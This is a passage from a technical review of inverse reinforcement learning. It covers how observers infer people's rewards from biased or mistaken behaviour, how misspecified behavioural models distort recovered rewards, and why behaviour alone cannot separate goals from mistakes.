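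Three experiments compared the model's conclusions with people's. In the first, 120 people saw evidence that an agent liked the café and then rated explanations of one of the two paths. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive agent's path and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated agent's. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing the agent's preferences or beliefs. The model and the people agreed on the three likeliest explanations for each path, and both favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. In the model, temptation explains a path only if the café's value falls within a narrow range.

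In the third experiment, an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking the longer route to the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The full model assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café, and 54% of 50 people judged that it did. The reported margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split, but they clearly did not just count the choices.

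These experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but people can be wrong about one another. The agent was also fictional, so the answers could not be checked against a real person's preferences. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies economists' models of sophisticated people who give extra weight to the present. It finds that choice data usually determine the discount factors in principle, but that precise estimates are hard to get. The standard approach uses circumstances that affect future rewards but not current ones, and these provide little information about preference reversals.

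### Learning what someone believes about the dynamics

A person can also plan well but have wrong beliefs about what their actions do. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) infers these beliefs by watching the person pursue goals the observer already knows. It assumes the person follows the maximum causal entropy model, but with the dynamics they believe in place of the real ones. The algorithm searches for the dynamics that make the person's actions most probable, then holds those dynamics fixed and infers the reward in a new task.

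This helps with the commuter who believes that connections fail a little over six times in ten. Suppose an employer sometimes pays the commuter to arrive quickly, so that only travel time matters on those days. If β is 0.1 and the commuter still takes the direct train on 70% of those days, the observer can calculate that the commuter expects 62% of connections to fail. This belief also fully explains the commuter's choices on ordinary days, so the observer correctly concludes that the commuter does not mind changing trains.

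A single known task may not be enough to identify the person's beliefs, because the algorithm could explain any action by supposing that the person expects it to lead straight to the goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, so that one set of beliefs has to explain the person's actions in all of them. They can also require that the outcome the person expects from an action be one that some action could really produce.

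In a simulated grid world, standard maximum causal entropy inference failed to learn the rewards of demonstrators with false beliefs. It recovered accurate rewards once it used an algorithm's estimate of those beliefs. Learning beliefs and rewards together from the same demonstrations worked better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The algorithm found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. An assistant used the physics inferred from their play to work out what each player was trying to do, then chose the action that would achieve it under the real physics. With its help, players landed successfully more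 often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is good evidence that the model was useful, but less direct evidence that the players held those beliefs. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would probably make the game easier whatever a player believed about gravity. The study with people did not test whether the method could recover an unknown reward.

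The known tasks are essential because someone with a fixed distortion in how they perceive outcomes can act exactly like an undistorted person in a different environment, as *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) proves.

### When a known bias reveals more than optimal behaviour

Chan and colleagues asked how much an observer could learn if it knew the demonstrator's bias exactly. They simulated every demonstrator because checking an inferred reward requires knowing the true reward, which nobody knows for real people.

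Chan and colleagues' first test used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Each action could lead to either of two next states. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched sequences of 3, 15 or 30 actions and calculated the exact probability of each reward function. The researchers scored the result by its *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function. Lower is better, and giving all 64 the same probability would score 4.16.

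With 30 actions, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than optimal behaviour did. Strong optimism did best, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and then Boltzmann noise with β = 10. An n of 0.1 describes someone who treats all possible outcomes as almost equally likely, which is the reverse of an illusion of control. Because the statistical comparison used the best setting of each bias, it shows that a known bias can help, but not that a typical one does. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, revealed less about the reward than optimal behaviour did.

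A bias helps the observer when it makes behaviour depend more on the unknown part of the reward. In the opening example, suppose the observer knows that the later reward is either 4 or 10. A demonstrator with a discount of 0.9 waits in both cases, so its choice reveals nothing. One with a discount of 0.5 waits for the 10 but not for the 4, so the observer can tell from a single choice which reward it is. If the possible values are instead 1 and 2, the demonstrator with the 0.9 discount is more informative, because it waits only for the 2, while the other takes the immediate reward in both cases.

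The grid-world test worked in the same way. The grid was a five-by-five sheet of ice with two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, and holes that carried a 10-point penalty. Each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time. In one example, the optimal demonstrator detoured around a hole to reach a reward of 4 whether the other, nearer reward was 0 or 1. A demonstrator that planned five steps ahead went for the nearer reward when it was 1 but not when it was 0, so its path revealed that reward's value.

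In the driving test, a simulated driver merged into a lane between two slower cars. The observer had to infer how much the driver cared about keeping to a target speed, choosing among four equally likely possibilities. Chan and colleagues also tested a second method, which estimates a single set of reward weights. The last two columns of the table show its results. On the driving score, 1 is optimal and 0 is what a car would earn by driving straight at a constant speed.

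| Steps the driver planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of estimated weights to true ones | Driving score under the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Inferring the reward from the driver who planned seven steps ahead worked little better than guessing among the four possibilities, which gives a log loss of 1.386, because that driver merged in much the same way whatever the reward. The more short-sighted drivers also merged when speed mattered little, but they went off the road to overtake when it mattered a lot. The second method started its search from the true weights, so its results are probably better than an observer could achieve in practice. The most accurate weights did not give the best driving score.

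Chan and colleagues also prove that the advantage of noisy behaviour can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one action has an unknown positive whole-number reward and the other has a reward of zero. An optimal demonstrator always takes the first action, whatever its reward. A Boltzmann demonstrator sometimes takes the other, and an observer who knows β can work out the reward from the exact frequency of that mistake. Estimating that frequency may take a lot of data. With β = 1, a reward of 5 produces about seven mistakes in a thousand choices and a reward of 6 produces two or three.

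They suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, to reveal more about what they want. This would help only if the robot knew that they were acting short-sightedly.

### What happens when the observer mistakes a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues also had the observer model every biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The results were often worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. Using the wrong model worsened the results far more than any difference in how informative the biases were, and it also worsened them greatly in the driving test.

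A single choice is enough to cause this. Suppose the later reward in the opening example is 4, but the observer initially considers 1, 2 and 4 equally likely. The demonstrator, whose discount is 0.5, takes the immediate reward of 1. An observer who assumes a discount of 0.9 and β = 10 then lowers the probability of 4 from one third to about one in 200 million. With the correct discount, the observer would still consider the three values almost equally likely, because the demonstrator would take the immediate reward in every case.

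Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so these results may exaggerate the practical harm. An observer can be badly wrong about the probabilities and still choose a reasonable action, for example if the same action is best under all the likely rewards.

Assuming the right type of bias often helped a great deal, even when the assumed degree was wrong. In the opening example, any assumed discount below 0.63 keeps the true value of 4 among the possibilities, although the correct discount is 0.5. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also worked better than assuming noise. This held when the demonstrator planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the observer assumed a low discount, and when the demonstrator had a low discount and the observer assumed a fixed number of steps. These tests changed one bias at a time, but real people may have several at once.

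### Evidence from newer methods and from people

In most newer simulations, modelling a bias helps when the bias is present. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a robot that learns from people's comparisons of ways to move through a crowd. Their simulated people dislike losses and overweight rare events. In the stronger of two versions of this bias, a 1% chance of losing one point counts 35 times as much as it should. A learner that ignored the bias chose worse actions than one that estimated it along with the reward. When the simulated people had no such bias, the simpler learner did better because it had fewer numbers to estimate from the same data.

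*GRAIL* (2026) supports the finding that a known bias can be informative. Its simulated agents took optimal paths but consistently favoured certain routes. Models trained on ten of these paths for each goal could identify an agent's goal in cases where a method based on optimal values could not. This approach needed examples of the bias for every goal the observer might have to recognise.

Some biases cannot be reproduced by any reward the observer can express. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who tends not to notice ice. The paper gives standard inference the true reward and lets it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted driver mostly avoided one of them and was too erratic. *More Than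 Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) attributes mistakes to fading memory. Its method recovered a simulated person's memory limit from fewer than 100 steps, given the correct general model of how memory fades.

Tests with people are rarer. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, collected Lunar Lander demonstrations from 10 people, who again failed to allow for gravity. The task was to infer where the player was trying to land. The error in the inferred landing site fell as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards the way these people played. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding that a partly correct model helps. But the demonstrator in the test was a program trained to imitate the 10 people, and the best model was that same program, so the observer had a more accurate model than is likely to be available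 in practice.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Its method learns one reward and several policies, each of which adds up that reward over a different number of steps. It then learns which policies best describe a person in each situation. The table shows how often each method's most probable action matched the person's, in episodes not used for training.

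| Method | Crossing the road | Driving on the highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies from moment to moment | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Limited foresight therefore describes these people better than unlimited foresight does, though copying their actions directly predicts their behavior even better. The recovered reward changed much less than the predictions did. The rewards from the standard method and the new one had an average correlation of 0.75 for crossing the road and 0.86 for driving. Training the same method twice gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing the road and 0.83 to 0.88 for driving.

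This looks less alarming than the simulations, in which the wrong model could ruin the inference. But the new method is not strictly short-sighted, because each policy also uses a learned estimate of what happens beyond its limit. Two similar methods can also make the same mistake. These participants' true rewards are unknown, so the study cannot show which recovered reward is closer to what they wanted.

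## How far a wrong behavioural model distorts the reward

A proof can cover every possible true reward, whereas experiments can test only a few. Two groups have used proofs to study the problem, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One found that a slightly wrong behavioural model can produce a completely wrong recovered reward. The other found that, under certain assumptions, improving the model reliably improves the recovered reward.

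### When a recovered reward counts as close

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat a behavioural model as a function that turns each reward into a policy. The demonstrator follows the function g, but the observer assumes f. If the true reward is R*, the observer sees the whole policy g(R*), so there is no sampling error. The observer then returns a reward R′ that would produce the same policy under the assumed model, so f(R′) = g(R*).

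The model f is *robust* to misspecification with g, up to an error ε, if every R′ that fits is within ε of R*, for every true reward R*. The definition also requires that f can explain every policy g can produce, and that the same error limit holds when f is correct.

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate used two yes-or-no tests of whether two rewards are close. The rewards pass the weaker test if they have the same optimal policies, and the stronger test if they rank all policies in the same order. Neither test measures the size of an error, so the 2024 paper uses the *STARC distance* (short for Standardised Reward Comparison).

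Ordinary distance between lists of rewards would be misleading. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it a long way without changing the ranking of policies, while a tiny reward and its exact opposite are close together and rank policies in opposite orders. The STARC distance removes such differences in three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that potential shaping and redistribution can produce from the original, take the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).
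2. Divide it by its length, unless the length is zero.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

Suppose an office worker values curry at 2 points, salad at 1 and soup at 0. With a single choice, potential shaping can only add the same amount to every option, so the shortest version of the reward vector averages zero and is (1, 0, −1). Dividing it by its length gives (0.71, 0, −0.71). The table compares four recovered rewards with this normalised reward.

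| Recovered values of curry, salad and soup | Same best option? | Same ranking of policies? | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | Yes | No | 0.24 |
| 2, 0, 1 | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 2 | No | No, exactly reversed | 1 |

The second reward puts the three dishes in the right order but still ranks some policies wrongly. The worker is indifferent between salad every day and an even mix of curry and soup, but this reward gives the salad a much higher score.

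The distance also limits how much an observer can lose by trusting the recovered reward. Let J be the expected return under the true reward, and suppose the recovered reward ranks policy π′ at least as high as π. Then

J(π) − J(π′) ≤ U × (STARC distance) × (highest J − lowest J)

where U is a constant. For some pair of policies the loss is also at least a fixed fraction of the same product. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, relative to what is at stake in the environment.

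### Which mistakes leave the answer intact

The optimality model is not robust to any misspecification, even by the weaker test. An observer who assumes optimality takes the demonstrator's actions to be the optimal ones. If the model is wrong, those are not exactly the optimal actions, so the recovered reward has the wrong optimal policies. This holds for the version of the model in which the demonstrator uses every optimal action. If the demonstrator uses only some of them, the observer can go wrong even when the model is correct. The result does not cover methods that allow departures from exact optimality.

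The Boltzmann model does better. Skalse and Abate prove that it recovers the correct optimal policies for any demonstrator that, in each state, gives every action some probability and the optimal actions the highest. The demonstrator's action frequencies can be quite different from those the exponential formula predicts. They also prove that this guarantee holds for no other kind of demonstrator.

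An observer can identify the best action and still rank the others wrongly. Suppose the worker has curry on 50% of days and, out of habit, soup on 40% and salad on 10%. An observer who assumes β = 1 correctly infers that curry is best, but puts salad 1.4 points below soup when it is really 1 point above. The STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is 0.66. If the canteen ran out of curry, an assistant using the inferred reward would order soup instead of salad.

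The full ranking is guaranteed only if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, though β may differ from the assumed value. β may depend on the reward but must be the same in every state, so the guarantee does not cover someone who chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the full ranking is likewise guaranteed only if nothing except the assumed α is wrong.

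The two noisy models are not safely interchangeable. Suppose the commuter dislikes a change of trains by 5 points, so the direct train is better by 1 point on average. If the commuter follows the entropy model with α = 10, they take the connecting train on 64% of days because the model adds a bonus for having two onward services at the junction. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model with the matching β of 0.1 recovers w = −1.9 and concludes that the commuter enjoys changing trains.

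Skalse and Abate also give an exact condition for robustness up to any error ε. It applies to models that, when correct, determine the ranking of policies. The condition is that the demonstrator behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward is within ε of the true one. A bias is therefore harmless if it amounts to a slight change in what the person wants. Skalse and Abate call the condition opaque, and it would be hard to check for a real person because the observer would need to know the true reward.

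Villin and colleagues prove a bound for demonstrators with a mismatched β or objective under a similar condition, that a nearby reward explains the behaviour. The bound does not cover demonstrators whose choices never vary.

### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model can guarantee that the recovered reward will be nearly right, however small the error in the model's predictions for every reward. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward produce small changes in the policy, as in the Boltzmann and entropy models.

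Suppose curry and soup are the only options and β is 1. The worker chooses curry on 50.25% of days if it is better by 0.01 points, and on 49.75% of days if it is worse by 0.01 points. A shift of half a percentage point in behaviour therefore reverses the inferred preference, which is a STARC distance of 1. The reversal matters little here because the worker barely cares which dish arrives. The distance is still 1 because it measures losses relative to the gap between the better and worse options, which is only 0.01 points.

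Skalse and Abate agree that such rewards are unlikely and ask whether excluding small rewards would help. They prove that requiring every reward to have the same length is not enough. Adding 10 points to both dishes gives 10.005 and 9.995 for one worker and the reverse for the other. Both rewards now have a length of about 14, but the preferences are as weak as before. In longer problems, potential shaping can also lengthen a reward without strengthening the preferences.

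### A slightly wrong discount

The results for the discount are harder to dismiss, because the person may care a lot about the outcome. Suppose a worker can walk straight to the office or stop at a café on the way. Reaching the office is worth 10 points and entering the café is worth 2. With a discount of 0.90 per step, the direct route is worth 10 and the café route is worth 2 + 0.90 × 10 = 11. If β is 1, the worker stops at the café on 73% of days.

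An observer who assumes a discount of 0.95 can explain this with only a small error by valuing the café at 1.5 points, since 1.5 + 0.95 × 10 is also 11. But the observer could also return a reward with a potential shaping term. Let Φ be 100 at the café and 0 elsewhere. Shaping with a discount of 0.95 adds 95 points for entering the café and subtracts 100 for leaving it one step later. At a discount of 0.95, the two cancel, so the new reward fits the behaviour perfectly. At 0.90, the subtraction is worth only 90 points, so the café route gains 5.

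The same calculation works for any environment. If the observer shapes the reward with discount γ₁ and the return uses discount γ₂, the total that the shaping adds is

Σ γ₂ᵗ (γ₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)) = −Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) Σ γ₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect how they rank. The other terms add a reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) for each step into a state s′, which is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for the café. With Φ = −100, the café would lose 5 points instead, and the direct route would look better by 4.5. A smaller error in the discount can distort the reward just as much, because Φ can be arbitrarily large. If the discounts differed by only 0.0001, a Φ of 50,000 would still add 5 points.

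Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount is wrong by any amount, no model that is unaffected by potential shaping can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5. This result covers all three standard models in every environment where actions affect what happens next. A distance of 0.5 is large, since a constant reward is exactly that far from any reward that expresses a preference.

The problem arises whichever discount one uses to compare the rewards. If one uses the worker's 0.90, the observer may have added shaping that does not change behaviour at 0.95. If one uses the observer's 0.95, workers whose true rewards differ by shaping at 0.90 still behave identically, so the observer cannot tell them apart. Published estimates of how quickly people discount the future vary widely, as Skalse and Abate point out, so an observer is unlikely to get the discount exactly right.

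The error does harm when the observer combines the reward with a discount other than 0.95, or reads it as a description of what the worker wants. But an assistant that also planned with a discount of 0.95 would still choose the café, because the wrong discount and the wrong reward cancel out in the original environment.

### Slightly wrong dynamics

Redistributing reward among the possible outcomes of an action causes the same problem when the observer has the wrong dynamics. The commuter's redistribution (10 points more for reaching the junction in time, 40 fewer for reaching it late) averaged zero with 80% of trains on time, but averages −0.5 points if the true figure is 79%. Changes 100 times as large would still average zero at 80%, but would lower the connecting route's average reward by 50 points at 79%. Skalse and Abate prove that no behavioural model unaffected by redistribution can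 guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the dynamics are even slightly wrong.

When the error in the dynamics is large, the rewards need not be extreme. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid where a move to the right ends up directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other moves slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 point for each of these three outcomes, and another gives −1 for the direct one and 2 for each diagonal. Under both, moves to the left have the opposite rewards. Both average 1 point for a move to the right, so they are indistinguishable on this grid. Without slipping, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

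Small errors may still usually lead to similar policies, as Skalse and Abate had expected, but the theorems show that this is not guaranteed. Skalse and Abate recommend developing algorithms less sensitive to such errors, and cite one that Viano and colleagues proposed in 2021 for observers with the wrong dynamics.

### Whether limits on the reward help

Preferring small or simple rewards can reduce the distortion but cannot rule out large errors. An observer with this preference would value the café at about 1.5 points and would not add 95 for entering it. But any rule that always returns the same reward for the same behaviour must be wrong for some people, because people with very different true rewards can behave identically. In the long version of their work, Skalse and Abate prove that such a rule makes no difference to the two yes-or-no tests. It can at best halve the largest distance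 between rewards that produce the same behaviour under the model. That distance is 1 when the discount or dynamics are wrong, so for some true reward the error is still at least 0.5.

Assumptions about the true reward do not help on their own either. Skalse and Abate attribute the problem with a wrong discount or wrong dynamics to the fact that, for every true reward, a very different reward fits equally well. To avoid this, the observer has to restrict both the rewards that people might have and the rewards that the method can return. For example, if rewards depend only on the state and action, no two of them differ by redistribution alone, and the proof about dynamics no longer applies. Even then, the recovered reward is not guaranteed to be accurate, and the true reward has to be in the restricted class.

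Limiting the size of rewards reduces the distortion in points. If every reward in the café example must lie between −10 and 10, two rewards can differ by at most 20 on any step. Leaving the café subtracts Φ, so Φ can be at most 20 and the distortion at most 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. Halving the error in the discount would halve this maximum distortion. But limiting rewards does not restore a guarantee on the STARC scale. The proof that rules one out relies on a reward and its exact opposite producing the same behaviour, and they remain opposites when scaled down.

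For the Boltzmann and entropy models, sufficiently small errors in the policy, discount or dynamics are guaranteed to produce small STARC distances if the size of the reward has an upper limit and the size of its smallest equivalent version has a lower limit. The lower limit excludes people with almost no preferences. Skalse and Abate do not state this result, but it follows from theirs and from standard facts about continuous functions on closed and bounded sets. The argument gives no figure for how small the errors have to be.

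*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves that a penalty on the reward can help in a related problem, where people compare trajectories instead of demonstrating a task. The learner cannot see the full state and must estimate it using an imperfect model of the dynamics. If ε is the average error in these estimates and ζ is the strength of the penalty, the bound on the bias has one part proportional to ε/√ζ and another proportional to √ζ. Setting ζ in proportion to ε makes both parts proportional to √ε, so reducing the estimation error to a quarter halves the bound.

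### A bound that improves with the model

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* begins with a negative result. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, which they estimate by maximum likelihood. They measure the error in the estimate by its squared distance from the true parameters, and the error in the behavioural model by the KL divergence between the person's actual choices and the model's predictions.

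When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an arbitrarily small error in the behavioural model can provably lead to a reward error more than half as large as the largest possible one. The proof takes a dataset and constructs a hypothetical person who behaves as the model predicts, except with a much higher probability density in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. The intervals are so narrow that the KL divergence between the person and the model stays small, even though they contain every recorded action.

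In Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's example, actions range from 0 to 1, and θ determines whether high or low actions are better. The only recorded action is 1, so the observer infers a θ near 1. The hypothetical person actually has a θ near 0 but overrates a tiny region around the action 1. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider such a case unlikely because the bias has to coincide with the data. The recorded action is the person's most likely one, but a new sample would almost never fall in such a narrow interval.

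Their positive result requires *strong log-concavity*. This means that as θ varies, the log-probability of any action curves downwards at a rate of at least some constant c > 0. They also assume that only one θ fits best. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) × KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions at the true θ

averaged over the states the person visits. The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data. The average log-likelihood peaks at the inferred θ and curves downwards, so at the true θ it is lower by at least c/2 times the squared error. But the drop cannot exceed the KL divergence at the true θ, because it equals that divergence minus the one at the inferred θ, which is never negative.

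In the café example without shaping, the only unknown is the value of the café. The person chooses the café on 73% of days. With the true value but the wrong discount, the model predicts 82%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.023. If the café's value lies between 0 and 3, c is about 0.07 and the error is at most 0.8. The actual error is 0.5. If the value could be as high as 6, c would be much smaller, because near-certain choices hardly change with value, and the limit would rise to 3.3.

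For bounded rewards, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also prove that the KL divergence is at most proportional to the error in the discount or dynamics, so it goes to zero as that error does. But the bound can be too loose to be useful. In the café example, it is 400, while the actual divergence is 0.023.

Log-concavity can fail even for sensible behaviour. Roughly, it requires that an action which becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises never becomes more attractive again. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. They warn that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it".

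### What the tests covered

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan tested the prediction on three small grids, each with lava, a nearby waypoint worth 1 point and a goal whose value the observer had to infer. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this risk and headed for the distant goal too often, while others discounted the future too heavily and settled for the waypoint. In every grid, when the demonstrator's policy was close to the model's, the error in the goal's inferred value was also small. The difference in policy predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did, because the same false belief changed behaviour more in one grid than in the others.

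They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the unknown was the horizontal position of the landing pad. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning to fly. With the program trained on ten people's play, the pattern held both when the assumed model improved and when the demonstrator moved from near-optimal play towards the program's style of play.

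In all these tests, the observer knew everything about the reward except one number. No two of the possible rewards differed by potential shaping or redistribution, so the failures that Skalse and Abate describe could not occur. The tests are good evidence that inference degrades gradually when the observer knows the form of the reward, but they provide little evidence about a flexible reward such as a neural network.

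### Why the two sets of results are compatible

The café example shows both results. If the café's value is the only unknown, an error of 0.05 in the discount changes the recovered value by 0.5 points, and a smaller error changes it by less. If every step can have its own reward of any size, the same error allows rewards that favour either route by any amount. The table compares the assumptions behind the two guarantees.

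| | Skalse and Abate | Hong, Bhatia and Dragan |
|---|---|---|
| When the guarantee must hold | For every true reward | On average over datasets, at the true reward |
| Measure of error in the reward | STARC distance | Squared distance between parameters |
| Rewards that fit equally well | Any number | Only one |
| Size of rewards | Unlimited | Bounded |

Skalse and Abate make three criticisms of the other paper: it measures error by the distance between parameters, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders; it assumes that only one reward fits, although most real problems have more than one; and it does not establish when log-concavity holds. The first criticism matters less in Lunar Lander, where an error in the pad's position is easy to interpret. The second is more serious, because assuming a unique reward excludes the rewards that cause trouble when the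 discount or dynamics are wrong.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan treat ambiguity and a wrong behavioural model as separate questions. They compare parameters because the loss in new environments has no general limit, since a small difference between rewards can have a large effect in a badly chosen environment. They acknowledge that better measures exist. Their objection to adversarial examples also applies to Skalse and Abate's theorems, because a single counterexample is enough to prove them. Skalse and Abate accept that a probabilistic analysis may be more relevant when some rewards are much likelier than others. If the true and recovered rewards both almost always fall in a class where the model is robust, the recovered reward is almost always close to the true one.

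Later work also obtains positive results by choosing one reward from those that fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses an anchoring assumption, like the economists' anchor action. It proves that the error in the reward is limited by the errors in two estimated quantities, the log-probabilities of the actions and their long-run values. The error in the log-probabilities can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 when the discount factor γ is 0.95. Log-probabilities are also sensitive to errors on rare actions. Estimating a probability of 1% as 0.1% is off by less than one percentage point but changes the logarithm by 2.3.

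*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites both groups' negative results as a reason to stop assuming a behavioural model and learn one from data instead. It says Skalse and Abate show that a wrong model almost always gives an incorrect reward. That is fair if a correct reward must rank policies exactly, but it leaves out the many wrong models for which the Boltzmann observer still recovers the right optimal policies.

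## Whether behaviour alone can separate goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine both the reward and the behavioural model, however much of it an observer sees. An observer who distrusts every ready-made behavioural model therefore cannot learn one together with the reward from demonstrations alone.

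They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and limits. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows the environment and what the person would do in every state. More observation would then add nothing, leaving only the question of which planner and reward produced the behaviour.

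Suppose an office worker has soup every day, although the canteen also serves curry. The table shows four explanations that fit perfectly.

| How the worker chooses | Value of soup | Value of curry | What an assistant should order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option | 1 | 0 | Soup |
| Takes the worst option | −1 | 0 | Curry |
| Takes soup whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Takes soup whatever the values are | 0 | 1 | Curry |

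The second row works for any behaviour, because a planner that minimises −R behaves exactly like one that maximises R. The last two rows use a planner that ignores the reward. Such a planner can produce any policy under any reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

Observing a perfect demonstrator in more environments can narrow down the reward. It does not separate an imperfect demonstrator's goals from their mistakes, because a planner that ignores the reward can also reproduce whatever the person does in the new environments. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward.

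### Why simplicity does not single out the right pair

When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. They show that some useless explanations are almost as simple as the simplest possible one.

Suppose the shortest program for the intended planner and reward is 10,000 bits long. Adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward gives a program for the person's policy. Another short instruction turns that policy into a planner that ignores its input, and pairing this planner with a reward of zero takes almost no extra space. If these additions take 100 bits in total, the resulting useless pair needs at most 10,100 bits, and fewer if there is a shorter way to produce the policy.

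A second useless pair combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does in each state, and 0 for everything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. An assistant that optimised this reward would copy the person, mistakes included. A third pair negates this reward and uses a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language that describes the intended pair in a single symbol, but that would build the answer into the language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem, because a planner that ignores the reward runs quickly. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs. But an explanation could then use one useless pair in half the states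 and another in the rest.

A near tie is not enough to defeat Occam's razor, though. In the usual formal version, each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, so a lead of 100 bits would make the intended pair about 10³⁰ times as probable as the useless one. The argument therefore also needs the intended pair to be longer than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with three informal arguments:

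- A reasonable account of a person has to say how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- People disagree about what is rational. Judgements differ between cultures and between individuals, and the same person's answers can depend on the order of the questions.
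- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to read preferences from behaviour for a very long time and have not found one.

The first argument shows that the intended pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too. The shortest program that produces that behaviour might work by representing goals and planning for them imperfectly, in which case the intended pair could be the simplest. The second argument is better, because choosing one account from many defensible ones takes extra information. The amount depends on the number of accounts, but choosing among 1,000 takes only about 10 bits. The third is weak evidence, since people have never been able to search through all short programs.

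The sign-flipped version of the intended pair is harder to dismiss. A program that picks the lowest value can be as short as one that picks the highest, and reversing the signs of a reward adds little or nothing to its length. Even if the conjecture is false and the intended pair is as simple as any, simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer it to the sign-flipped version.

A similar construction is possible in physics, where the "laws" could be a list of everything that happens. Such a list predicts those events as well as real laws do, but it can't be used to work out what would have happened under other conditions. Separating goals from mistakes requires this kind of counterfactual, because an observer has to know what the person would have done without the mistakes.

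### What has to be added

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The observer cannot get these assumptions from observation. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of them.

If the observer makes the modest assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want, they can rule out the explanation that the worker always takes the worst option. This assumption doesn't exclude a reward for "whatever the person does", because the person is perfectly successful under that reward. To exclude it, the observer might also assume that people care about what they eat and not about matching their own habits.

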